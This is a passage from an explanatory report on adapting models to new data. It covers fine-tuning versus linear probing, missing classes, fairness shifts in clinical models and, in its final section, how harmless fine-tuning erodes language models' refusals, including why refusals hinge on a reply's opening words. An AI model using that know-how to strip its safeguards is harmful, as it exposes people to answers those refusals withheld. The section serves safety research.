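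| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| Average over all datasets | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten test sets whose images differed from the training data, and the two exceptions closely imitated that data. Fine-tuning also did better on different images, by 71% to 66%, with a weaker pretrained model, so freezing the features is only a good idea if they are good to begin with. The two-stage remedy had the best average accuracy both on images like the training data and on different ones, but on the satellite images from North America it was almost 5 points less accurate than fine-tuning.

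The experiments support the proposed mechanism, but some support it more strongly than others. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning still scored lower, at 61.3% against 67.1%, when the researchers used the out-of-distribution images to decide when to stop training. In the animal test, the features moved an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar species and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the gap is small, so the mismatch may not explain the whole loss. The two-stage method moved the features less than a tenth as far.

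### When whole classes are missing

In these tests, the training data contained every class and only the appearance of the images changed. In *Holistic Transfer*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied target data that lack some classes. They used Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. They trained a model on all 65 classes in one style, fine-tuned it on 30 of them in a second style, and tested it on all 65 in the second style.

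Average accuracy on the 35 missing classes fell from 65.7% to 22.4%. With the two-stage remedy, it fell to 15.6%, probably because a last layer trained on only 30 classes learns never to predict the other 35. The remedy was designed for unfamiliar appearances, and it seems to reduce accuracy further when the problem is missing classes.

The researchers found the same pattern with automatic wildlife cameras at 21 new locations. They fine-tuned a model on each camera's earlier pictures and tested it on later ones. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 51.1% on species that had already appeared at that camera, and fell from 26.4% to 1.9% on species that had not. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.4%, so anyone who checked only that figure would have missed both effects.

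The study also included a deliberately extreme case with six pairs of mushrooms, each consisting of a toxic species and a harmless lookalike. Fine-tuning on the harmless species raised accuracy on them from 23.3% to 63.3%, but the share of toxic mushrooms that the model missed rose from 46.7% to 96.7%. The best method in the study reduced the miss rate only to 83.3%.

Suppose a new clinic fine-tunes a model that recognises many lung diseases, but its staff have labelled only the common ones. Over the next year, the clinic sees 950 patients with common diseases and 50 with rare ones such as tuberculosis. In this invented example, the original model correctly identifies 80% of the common cases and 70% of the rare ones. After fine-tuning, it identifies 90% of the common cases but only 20% of the rare ones.

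The clinic's test set contains no rare diseases, so it shows only the improvement in accuracy on common diseases, from 80% to 90%. Accuracy over all 1,000 patients also rises, from 79.5% to 86.5%. But errors on rare diseases rise from 15 to 40, while errors on common ones fall from 190 to 95. Fine-tuning therefore increases total harm if an error on a rare disease is more than 3.8 times as bad as one on a common disease. That seems quite likely for tuberculosis, which can spread to other people while untreated.

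### What fine-tuning damages

The clinic may be able to repair much of this damage, because the model has not necessarily forgotten the rare diseases. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues examined which parts of a model fail when classes are missing in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024). They classified each image by comparing its features with the average features of each class, which tests the features without the last layer. On Office-Home, accuracy on the missing classes rose from 73.7% before fine-tuning to 75.8% after. The fine-tuned models could also still tell the missing classes apart when the options were limited to those classes.

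A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. The problem was that fine-tuning had raised the scores of the labelled classes relative to all the others. For example, the clinic's original model might give a tuberculosis patient 4 for tuberculosis, 3 for pneumonia and 1 for a fungal infection. After fine-tuning on common diseases, the scores might be 2, 5 and 0. Tuberculosis still scores higher than the fungal infection, but the model now picks pneumonia.

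Mai and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to the score of every missing class. Adding 3.5 raises this patient's tuberculosis score to 5.5, which is now the highest. But a pneumonia patient with 6 for pneumonia and 3 for tuberculosis would then get 6.5 for tuberculosis and the wrong diagnosis. The clinic identifies more rare cases but misdiagnoses some common ones, much as it would by moving a decision threshold.

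The table shows this trade-off on Office-Home, with accuracy in percent. The two corrections set the constant without images of the missing classes. One uses the average gap between the scores of labelled and missing classes. The other treats some labelled classes as missing and finds the constant that balances the two groups.

| Model | All 65 classes | 30 classes with target data | 35 classes without |
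|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 53.5 | 88.3 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuned, average-gap correction | 65.0 | 87.7 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuned, pretend-missing correction | 72.2 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all 65 classes | 82.1 | 81.2 | 82.9 |

The average-gap correction doubled accuracy on the missing classes and lowered it by less than 1 point on the others. The pretend-missing correction recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost on the missing classes but lowered accuracy on the others by 6 points. On another group of eight image datasets, it cut accuracy on the labelled classes from 86.4% to 47.1%, well below the original model's 59.3%. The clinic would need at least a few labelled rare cases to check whether a correction had worked. Labelled examples of every class would be better still, as the last row shows.

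Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning damages features, which seems to contradict this result, but their models started with a random last layer. Mai and colleagues kept a last layer that already worked for every class, and the theory predicts less distortion in that case. They also tested the missing classes in the same style as the tuning data. The benefit was smaller when the labelled classes were all of one kind, such as dogs or animals, and the missing ones included televisions and trucks. Fine-tuning might therefore help a clinic less with tumours if it has labelled only infections.

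### When target data do harm

The clinic could instead borrow X-rays of rare diseases from the university hospital and train on both sets together. Banatt, Rajendran and Packer (2023) tested this common strategy in *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training* and found that it can fail badly.

One experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green, with green as the target domain. A network trained only on red digits from 5 to 9 recognised 97.2% of green digits from 5 to 9. When the researchers added green digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, accuracy on green digits from 5 to 9 fell to 0.0%, with every one labelled as a digit from 0 to 4. The network had seen green only on digits from 0 to 4, so it had learned to rule out all other digits when the colour was green.

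The clinic's training data would have the same pattern. Every image from its own scanner would show a common disease, and every image of tuberculosis would come from the university hospital. A model could learn that images from the clinic's scanner never show tuberculosis, and this rule would hold for the whole training set. Validation images from the same two sources would not reveal the mistake.

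Banatt and colleagues repeated the test with real pictures from two datasets. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and VLCS combines four photograph collections covering five kinds. The researchers trained a model on some classes from the target domain and the rest from another domain, then tested it on target images of the classes from the other domain. In PACS, adding the target data lowered accuracy in all twelve pairings of domains, from an average of 59% to 27%. In the worst case, accuracy on sketches fell from 65.4% to 0.4% when the model had learned the tested classes from photographs. In VLCS, accuracy fell in eleven of twelve pairings, from an average of 76% to 36%, and rose from 82.4% to 87.5% in the other.

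These comparisons are somewhat unfair, because the model without target data had fewer classes to confuse. To address this, the researchers ran a control experiment in which the extra classes came from a third domain instead of the target domain, so the model had just as many classes to choose from. With art as the target, accuracy stayed close to that of the model with no extra classes, although it dropped somewhat when the extra classes came from photographs, which look fairly similar to art. So most of the harm came from the target data, not from adding classes or another domain.

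The effect began to fade once the researchers added target images of the uncovered classes, equal in number to about 5% to 20% of the borrowed images. None of the seven special training methods they tried on PACS eliminated it. Ordinary training lost an average of 32 points, and a version of the discriminator method lost 23. The best method, which puts more weight on whichever domain the model handles worst, still lost 12, and it requires knowing which domain each image came from. The researchers studied only image classification and did not test very large models.

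### Averaging the old and new models

Engineers who have both the original and the fine-tuned weights can average them:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Setting *α* closer to 0 keeps more of the old model. Weight averaging takes almost no computation and needs no extra data. Wortsman and colleagues found earlier that it restores much of a model's ability to handle unfamiliar image styles.

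Averaging the weights does less for missing classes. In the Office-Home tests by Tu and colleagues, it raised accuracy on those classes only from 22.4% to 25.3%. The gain was much larger, from 43.4% to 60.4%, when the researchers had frozen the last layer during fine-tuning, but the figures imply that averaging also lowered accuracy on the labelled classes from about 88% to about 80%.

Averaging the two models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights after ordinary fine-tuning. It raised accuracy on the missing classes from 22.4% to 50.9% and seems to have lowered accuracy on the labelled ones by only 2 or 3 points. But the clinic would have to run both models on every X-ray.

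### Forgetting in language models

A hospital that will never again use the model in its original setting may not care how well it would do there. Forgetting matters more for large language models, because people expect a model tuned for one task to keep its general abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. In one test, the share of mathematics problems answered correctly rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the required format. Software that expects that format might not be able to use the correct answers.

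The losses can vary widely between subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) gives results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights after fine-tuning on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems. Performance fell by 12.0% on engineering questions, 5.7% on physics, 3.7% on law and 0.4% on biology, and it also fell slightly on mathematics.

Some of this forgetting is avoidable. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. They compared the settings that gave the best score on the new task with gentler ones, which had a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) and a smaller batch size (the number of examples per step). With the gentler settings, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of about one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on a set of older skills, including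 coding, following instructions and general knowledge.

They suggest that developers choose the settings that maximise the sum of two changes in accuracy, on the new task and on the old skills:

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

By this measure, the gentler settings score about 8 points higher. In the main experiments, the second term is an average over nine skills, so an 18-point drop in one skill would lower the average by only 2 points. A developer who depends on one skill would do better to limit how far that skill may fall.

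Other researchers are less confident in small learning rates. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that lowering the rate reduces forgetting, but the model then does less well on the new task. It instead proposes taking smaller steps when the model's errors are large, usually early in training. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) found that a method for keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour preserved more general ability than a low learning rate did, with similar results on the new task. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, which allows more steps on the same data. This may be why their gentler settings lost so little.

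Another remedy is to mix old or general data into the fine-tuning set. *Finetune Once* (2025) reports that this often preserves general ability, but that the best proportion differs between fields, so developers have to search for it each time. Testing five mixes, with one to five parts general data for each part specialist data, means processing 20 times as much data as the specialist set contains. Many developers can't mix in the original data because the companies that trained the base models keep some or all of it private. A clinic could face the same obstacle if privacy rules prevented the university hospital from sharing its X-rays.

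## Which groups of people gain or lose?

Adapting a model can raise its average accuracy while making it worse for some of the people it serves. Suppose 80% of a hospital's cases come from one group of patients and 20% from another. If adaptation raises accuracy from 90% to 95% for the larger group and lowers it from 80% to 70% for the smaller one, the average still rises from 88% to 90%.

Out of 1,000 patients, errors fall from 80 to 40 in the larger group and rise from 40 to 60 in the smaller one. If every error does equal harm, total harm falls by a sixth. But this is a risk shift, because the chance of an error for each member of the smaller group rises from 20% to 30%. At Hirosaki, errors moved between diseases in a similar way. The hospital can detect a move between groups of people only if it records each patient's group.

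### Two measures of fairness

Researchers usually describe such differences with statistical measures of fairness. One is equal positive rates, also known as demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. For groups *g* and *h*, and with *Ŷ* = 1 when the model raises an alarm, the gap is:

$$\Delta_{\text{pos}} = \big|P(\hat Y=1 \mid g) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid h)\big|$$

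The other is equal error rates, or equalised odds, which compares people whose correct answer *Y* is the same:

$$\Delta_{\text{err}}(y) = \big|P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y,\, g) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y,\, h)\big|$$

This gap has to be zero both for sick patients (*y* = 1), so that the model has the same recall in every group, and for healthy ones (*y* = 0), so that it raises false alarms equally often in each group.

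Equal error rates across groups can conflict with flagging an equal share of each group. If 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease, a perfect model has equal error rates but flags men at three times the rate of women. Forcing it to flag equal shares would create errors, so equal error rates usually make more sense for a diagnosis. Neither measure guarantees a good model, since a model that never flags anybody satisfies both.

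### How a fair model becomes unfair

Covariate shift can make both the share of patients flagged and the recall differ between groups. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia at every age. A model flags 10% of younger patients and finds 90% of their pneumonia cases, but it flags 30% of patients over 70 and finds only 60% of theirs. At the university hospital, half of the men and half of the women are over 70, so the model flags 20% of each sex and has a recall of 75% for each.

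At the district hospital, 80% of the women and 30% of the men are over 70. The model now flags 26% of women and 16% of men, and its recall is 66% for women and 81% for men. It flags women more often and still misses more of their cases, although it treats a man and a woman of the same age identically.

Label shift can make a model flag two groups at different rates, but it doesn't change the model's error rates within each group. Suppose that, for both sexes, a model finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If 20% of men and 20% of women are sick, it flags 26% of each. In a mining town where 30% of men and 5% of women are sick, it flags 34% of men and 14% of women. The error rates are still the same for men and women, because sick and healthy people of each sex look the same as before.

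This second failure may not be unfair, since more of the men are sick. But even with equal error rates, about 79% of the alarms for men in the mining town are correct, compared with 32% for women, so a woman with an alarm is much more likely than a man with one to have an unnecessary follow-up.

### How unfair can it become?

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove upper limits on these gaps in the target domain. The general idea is to state how far each group's data could move, then find the largest gap that any such move could produce. For positive rates in two groups under covariate shift, the limit is:

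$$\Delta_{\text{pos}}^t \le \Delta_{\text{pos}}^s + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\text{Var}_s[\omega_g]}$$

Here *β* is the share of a group that the model flags in the source domain. The weight *ω* is a kind of patient's share of that group in the target domain divided by its share in the source domain. In the example above, women over 70 have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and younger women have a weight of 0.4, so the variance of *ω* is 0.36 for women. It is 0.16 for men. With *β* at 0.2 for both sexes, the two terms are 0.24 and 0.16, so the gap in positive rates is at most 40 percentage points.

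The actual gap was 10 points. The limit is loose partly because it must also hold for models whose alarms depend much more on age.

Under label shift, the limit for two groups is:

$$\Delta_{\text{pos}}^t \le \Delta_{\text{pos}}^s + \sum_g B_g\,\big|\beta_g^+ - \beta_g^-\big|$$

*B* is the largest possible change in a group's disease rate, and the two *β*s are the model's recall and false-alarm rate for that group. In the mining town, the disease rate rose by 10 points for men and fell by 15 points for women, so the limit is 0.8 × (0.10 + 0.15), or 20 points, which equals the actual gap. If the disease rate had risen by 10 points for both sexes, the actual gap would have been zero, but the limit would have been 16 points because the formula doesn't include the direction of each change.

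The label-shift limit grows as a model gets better at separating sick from healthy people. A model that flags people at random would keep equal positive rates under any label shift, which is another reason not to rely on that measure alone.

Chen and colleagues compared their limits with US census data on about 1.6 million people, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they moved models from 2014 to 2018 within a state, the label-shift limit was higher than the actual change in the gap between men and women but had the same order of magnitude. When they moved models between states, the covariate-shift limit on positive rates was useful only for some decision thresholds.

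The guarantees assume that someone knows how far each group's data could move, and that the move within each group is a pure covariate shift or a pure label shift. Chen and colleagues point out that when both shifts happen together, one cannot simply add the two limits without knowing more about the distributions in between.

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, prove another bound, similar in form to Ben-David's. The gap between groups in false-alarm rates in the target domain is at most the gap in the source domain, plus a distance between domains for each group, an allowance for sampling error and terms like Ben-David's λ. Each group's distance counts equally, however small the group.

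Their distances compare only people whose correct answer is "no", so engineers still need target labels to identify them. This is true even though the λ term, which engineers couldn't measure in the Ben-David bound, seems to be removed. Their λ terms can be zero, because a model that never raises an alarm has no false alarms in either domain.

### Clinical models in new places

In practice, moving a model rarely satisfies these assumptions. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from 17 US sites, and then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage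 points in the United States and 12.86 in Colombia.

Tests on the data found several shifts at once. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Some conditions were more or less common even among people of the same age and sex. The images also differed, for instance in how many photographs doctors took per case. None of the simple guarantees applies when these shifts occur together.

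Their other model predicts which intensive-care patients will stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on data from general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the disadvantaged groups changed. For patients aged 45 to 64, the model did relatively badly in the general units but relatively well in the cardiac units.

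Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across ages in the general units, where it was trained. The adjustment cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8 but raised it to 11.4 in the cardiac units, where doctors might use the model next.

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; journal version published in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested how common this problem is. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to predict three conditions or a clear scan. They compared groups by age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race, then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

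Models with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high one elsewhere, but their fairness elsewhere was much harder to predict from their fairness in Boston. For fluid around the lungs, the models with the smallest gaps between age groups in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and positive but weak in another 3.

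Moving a model can open a gap between men and women. One model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy about equally often. When it was moved to Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

These results show that moving a model can create or widen gaps between groups, but not whether training on target data would close them. Yang and colleagues did no such training, and neither did Schrouff and colleagues in their main experiments.

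### Does target data narrow the gap?

In *Segmenting across places*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested adaptation using satellite images of Chinese cities and the surrounding countryside. Their model labels each point in an image as one of seven kinds of land cover, such as buildings, roads or forest. They trained it on four urban and four rural districts, then tested it on two new districts of each type.

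They also adapted it by self-training, in which a model labels unlabelled target images and then trains on the labels it is most confident about. CBST and IAST are two versions that choose the labels differently. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. The average is over all seven classes.

| Method | Rural, average | Urban, average | Gap | Rural, worst class | Urban, worst class |
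|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.364 | 0.486 | 0.122 | 0.061 | 0.244 |
| CBST | 0.374 | 0.523 | 0.149 | 0.017 | 0.362 |
| IAST | 0.376 | 0.493 | 0.117 | 0.030 | 0.232 |

Both methods raised the average in both kinds of district. CBST helped the urban districts more, which widened the gap between the two kinds by 22%. Zhang and colleagues write that both methods widened the gap on every measure, but in their figures IAST slightly narrowed the gap in the average.

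A gap can widen without anybody losing. The worst-class scores are more worrying, because the rural score fell by half with IAST and by nearly three quarters with CBST. A government that used such maps to direct disaster relief might have better information about cities but worse information about one kind of rural land.

The researchers suggest that adaptation worked less well in rural districts because they differ more from one another. Maximum mean discrepancy, the distance measure from the Sendai and Hirosaki study, was 0.262 between source and target images for rural districts and 0.207 for urban ones. The explanation is plausible, but with only two target districts of each kind, the result could also reflect which districts the researchers happened to test.

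Labelled target data gave more encouraging results in experiments by Schumann and colleagues. They used two datasets, one for predicting incomes and the other for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They tested whether reducing the gap between men and women also helps to reduce the gap between racial groups in the same data, and vice versa, so their "domains" were not different places.

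The table shows the percentage-point gap in false-alarm rates with 50 labelled examples from each group in the target comparison. The last column shows the gap with an added penalty that makes the model's outputs similar for source and target examples.

| Task and move | Source only | Target only | Both | Both, with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender to race | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
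| Income, race to gender | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending, gender to race | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reoffending, race to gender | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Adding target data to the source data narrowed the gap in all four cases, and matching narrowed it further. On the reoffending data, the gap was wider with target data alone than with source data alone, perhaps because 50 examples per group are too few to correct a model reliably. With 1,000 examples per group, matching no longer had a clear advantage on the income data.

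These results are promising but modest. On the income data, the variation between runs was often as large as the differences between methods. The researchers also report the smallest gap each method achieved, which probably makes all of them look better than they are. The experiments did not include the changes in patients and equipment that a hospital faces when it moves a model to another town.

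### Remedies aimed at groups

*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version of self-training that takes groups into account. It builds on consistency training, in which the model labels an image and then learns to give the same answer for altered copies, such as those with a different crop or colours. The ordinary method uses only confident labels, so the model can learn mostly from groups it already handles well. The proposed version calculates the penalty for inconsistent answers separately for each group and gives more weight to groups with few confident labels.

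One experiment measured how error rates differed between racial groups when a model that classifies faces by gender was moved from one collection of photographs to another. A model trained to be fair on the source data had an accuracy of 74.4% on the target data and an average error-rate gap of 9.8 points between groups. Ordinary consistency training raised accuracy to 83.9% but left the gap at 9.3 points. The balanced version of consistency training reached 85.5% and cut the gap to 5.7 points, which is still about twice its gap on the source data.

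The method doesn't need target labels, but it does need a record of which group each person belongs to, and that information is often missing. For example, Yang and colleagues used six X-ray collections, only two of which record race.

It also depends on altering images in ways that resemble the real difference between domains. When An and colleagues used only cropping and flipping, accuracy fell to 77.3%, although the gap stayed small at 4.3 points. Cropping an X-ray may imitate a different scanner position, but not the way a disease looks different in older people.

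If a hospital has no individual records from the target population, published statistics may still help. *Domain Adaptive Decision Trees* (2023) adapts decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 70. At each step, training normally picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, across the source population. The method adjusts this calculation using outside information about the target population.

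As with reweighting, a question that is useful mainly for older patients gets more weight if the target population is older, so the tree is more likely to include it. The paper reports better accuracy and fairness than a standard tree on real data from a shifted population. But population statistics describe who lives in a place, not how disease appears in them, so this method can't detect concept shift in any group.

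Labelled target samples can fill that gap if they include enough people from each group. Suppose a hospital labels 1,000 patients at random, and 5% belong to a minority. If 10% of each group is sick, the sample has about five sick minority patients, and each missed case lowers the model's measured recall for that group by about 20 percentage points. The hospital could instead label 500 minority patients and 500 others, and get about 50 sick patients in each group. To estimate the average for the whole hospital, it would then weight each minority patient by 0.1 and each other patient by 1.9.

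Small samples can also make a fair model look unfair. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) finds that standard checks often flag gaps in small groups that are essentially noise, while fixed thresholds miss real gaps in larger groups. This is a particular problem for groups defined by several traits at once, such as older Black women. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adjust to the size of each group and identify when a group is too small to draw a conclusion. An inconclusive result doesn't show that the model is fair, so the hospital needs more data.

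### Does equalising groups make everyone worse off?

Critics of fairness measures object that enforcing them can lower accuracy for everyone. Suppose a hospital's model finds 90% of cases in men and 80% in women. The hospital could make the two rates equal by ignoring one in nine correct alarms for men, but this would leave more men untreated without helping any women.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing equality between groups can worsen performance for all of them. They also found that, in models that predict a clear scan, smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to come with larger gaps in calibration, which is how well a predicted chance matches the real frequency. An uncalibrated model might predict a 10% chance of disease for older patients when 20% of them have it, and doctors who rely on that figure could treat too few of them.

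However, groups can be made more equal without making the better-off group worse off. When Yang and colleagues tested models on the hospital data they were trained on, several methods closed large gaps with little or no loss of AUROC. An and colleagues' balanced method both raised accuracy and narrowed the gap. These examples show that a trade-off can sometimes be avoided, but they don't prove that it always can.

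A hospital can also use the measures to find groups for which a model performs badly, without requiring every gap between groups to be zero. It could require that adaptation not leave any group worse off. That rule would reject the adapted model in this section's first example, where the smaller group's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but it would allow a model that helped both groups, even if it helped one more.

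In that example, the hospital could do better than with either model alone by using the adapted model for the larger group and the original for the smaller one. Average accuracy would then be 92%. The hospital would have to keep two models and know each patient's group, and some patients may object to a hospital choosing a model by race or sex. The accuracy gap would also be 15 points, compared with 10 before adaptation, so a hospital that judged fairness only by the size of the gap would reject this arrangement, even though it would make one group better off and neither worse off.

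## Does fine-tuning a language model for a new field weaken its safety training?

Fine-tuning often weakens safety training, but the size of the effect varies enormously. A set of medical questions, contracts or computer programs contains few or no harmful requests, so training on it does little or nothing to maintain the model's learned habit of refusing them. Tests on the new data can therefore miss a decline in refusals, just as tests on a clinic's X-rays can miss a decline in detecting rare diseases that don't appear in them.

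Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published the first widely cited evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user has no bad intentions, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Common, harmless data sets could have this effect, though they weakened safety training less than harmful examples did. Some people remove a model's safeguards on purpose, but a hospital or law firm could also weaken them by accident when fine-tuning a model for its own work.

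### How much safety is lost?

Researchers usually measure the loss of safety with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer. The "attack" is often just a direct request.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, used this measure to study services that fine-tune a model on a customer's data. They took a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with no safety training and trained it on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on one of three ordinary tasks and tested it on three sets of harmful requests, with another model judging the answers.

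The average attack success rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on 5,000 school mathematics problems and 46.4% after 10,000 programming tasks, but only 6.2% after 5,000 sentences from film reviews, which the model had to label as positive or negative. This may be because mathematics and programming teach the model to write out a full solution to whatever it is asked, while a review needs only a label. The rate also rose in a Mistral model after fine-tuning on harmless data.

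These models had only the researchers' own safety training, which is probably much less extensive than a commercial developer's. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two models that developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. Some runs changed all the weights, and others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives percentages, and its general knowledge scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

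| Model and method | Unsafe answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | Knowledge: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

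Full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples removed most of the models' refusals. Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety fell much further than knowledge, but the training also damaged the models in general. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option knowledge questions, and few developers would release a model in that state. LoRA did far less damage, and after LoRA training on 100 examples, both models gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than before.

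Fine-tuning can also severely weaken a model's safety while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes models that take spoken input. After one of them, Kimi-Audio, was fine-tuned on harmless questions and answers, its attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose by 53.5 percentage points, while its accuracy on an unrelated reasoning test fell by only 5.3 points.

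### Medicine, law and finance

Alpaca and school mathematics are stand-ins for the data a specialist would use. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with 1 to 3 billion weights on real medical, legal and financial data sets. The attack success rate of the safety-trained models rose by an average of 3.3 points. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Google's Gemma 2 on medical data. Paramkusham used a form of LoRA throughout, which may be one reason the increases were small.

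The larger loss was in accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2's score fell 5.6 to 6.9 points after medical or financial training, while Llama 3.2's rose about 2 points after legal or financial training. In a medical model, confidently repeated falsehoods may do more harm than occasional failures to refuse requests its users would never make.

Evidence on released specialist models is also mixed. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to give one patient another patient's medication. They compared 14 medical models with the general models these were built from and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training.

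With only 14 pairs, this test could easily miss a moderate effect. The general models may also have had little safety to lose. The median model with publicly downloadable weights broke medical ethics in 72.8% of its responses, compared with 23.7% for proprietary models.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, tested three released specialist models. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, refused 99% of unsafe medical requests. Mathstral, a mathematics model, responded safely to 92% of a set of sensitive questions, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, wrote insecure code in 18% of tests. Gan and colleagues conclude that specialisation weakened safety most in programming and least in medicine. But their main results include no figures for the same models before specialisation, so they can't show how much safety each model lost. The fields are also hard to compare, because insecure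 code is a different kind of failure from a missing refusal.

It is hard to say how common serious safety losses are among shared models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, but it selects well-documented ones and includes some that their makers intended to be unsafe, so an average over its sample would not describe the typical model. Most of the other evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models may behave differently.

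### Why are refusals so fragile?

One explanation is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. For a request *x* and an answer made of tokens *w₁*, *w₂* and so on:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x)\,P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\,P(w_3 \mid x, w_1, w_2)\cdots$$

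Suppose a safe model opens its reply to a harmful request with "I'm sorry" 98% of the time. It gives a harmful answer 1% of the time after that opening and 90% of the time after any other. Overall, it answers harmfully about 2.8% of the time (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90).

Suppose that fine-tuning on thousands of direct answers cuts the share of replies that open with "I'm sorry" to 30% and changes nothing else. The rate of harmful answers would then rise to about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show how a change in the opening alone could undo most of a model's refusals.

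Guo and colleagues tested something close to this by making fine-tuned models begin their responses with an apologetic refusal phrase. This cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version of Llama 3.1 trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version trained with about 10,000. How a response begins therefore accounts for much of the loss of safety, but the version trained with 256 examples still gave unsafe answers to about a third of requests after the refusal phrase.

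Another explanation is that a model stays safe only while its weights remain within a limited region, sometimes called a safety basin. To look for signs of one, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026) fine-tuned a copy of each model on harmful answers and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far its weights drifted in that direction.

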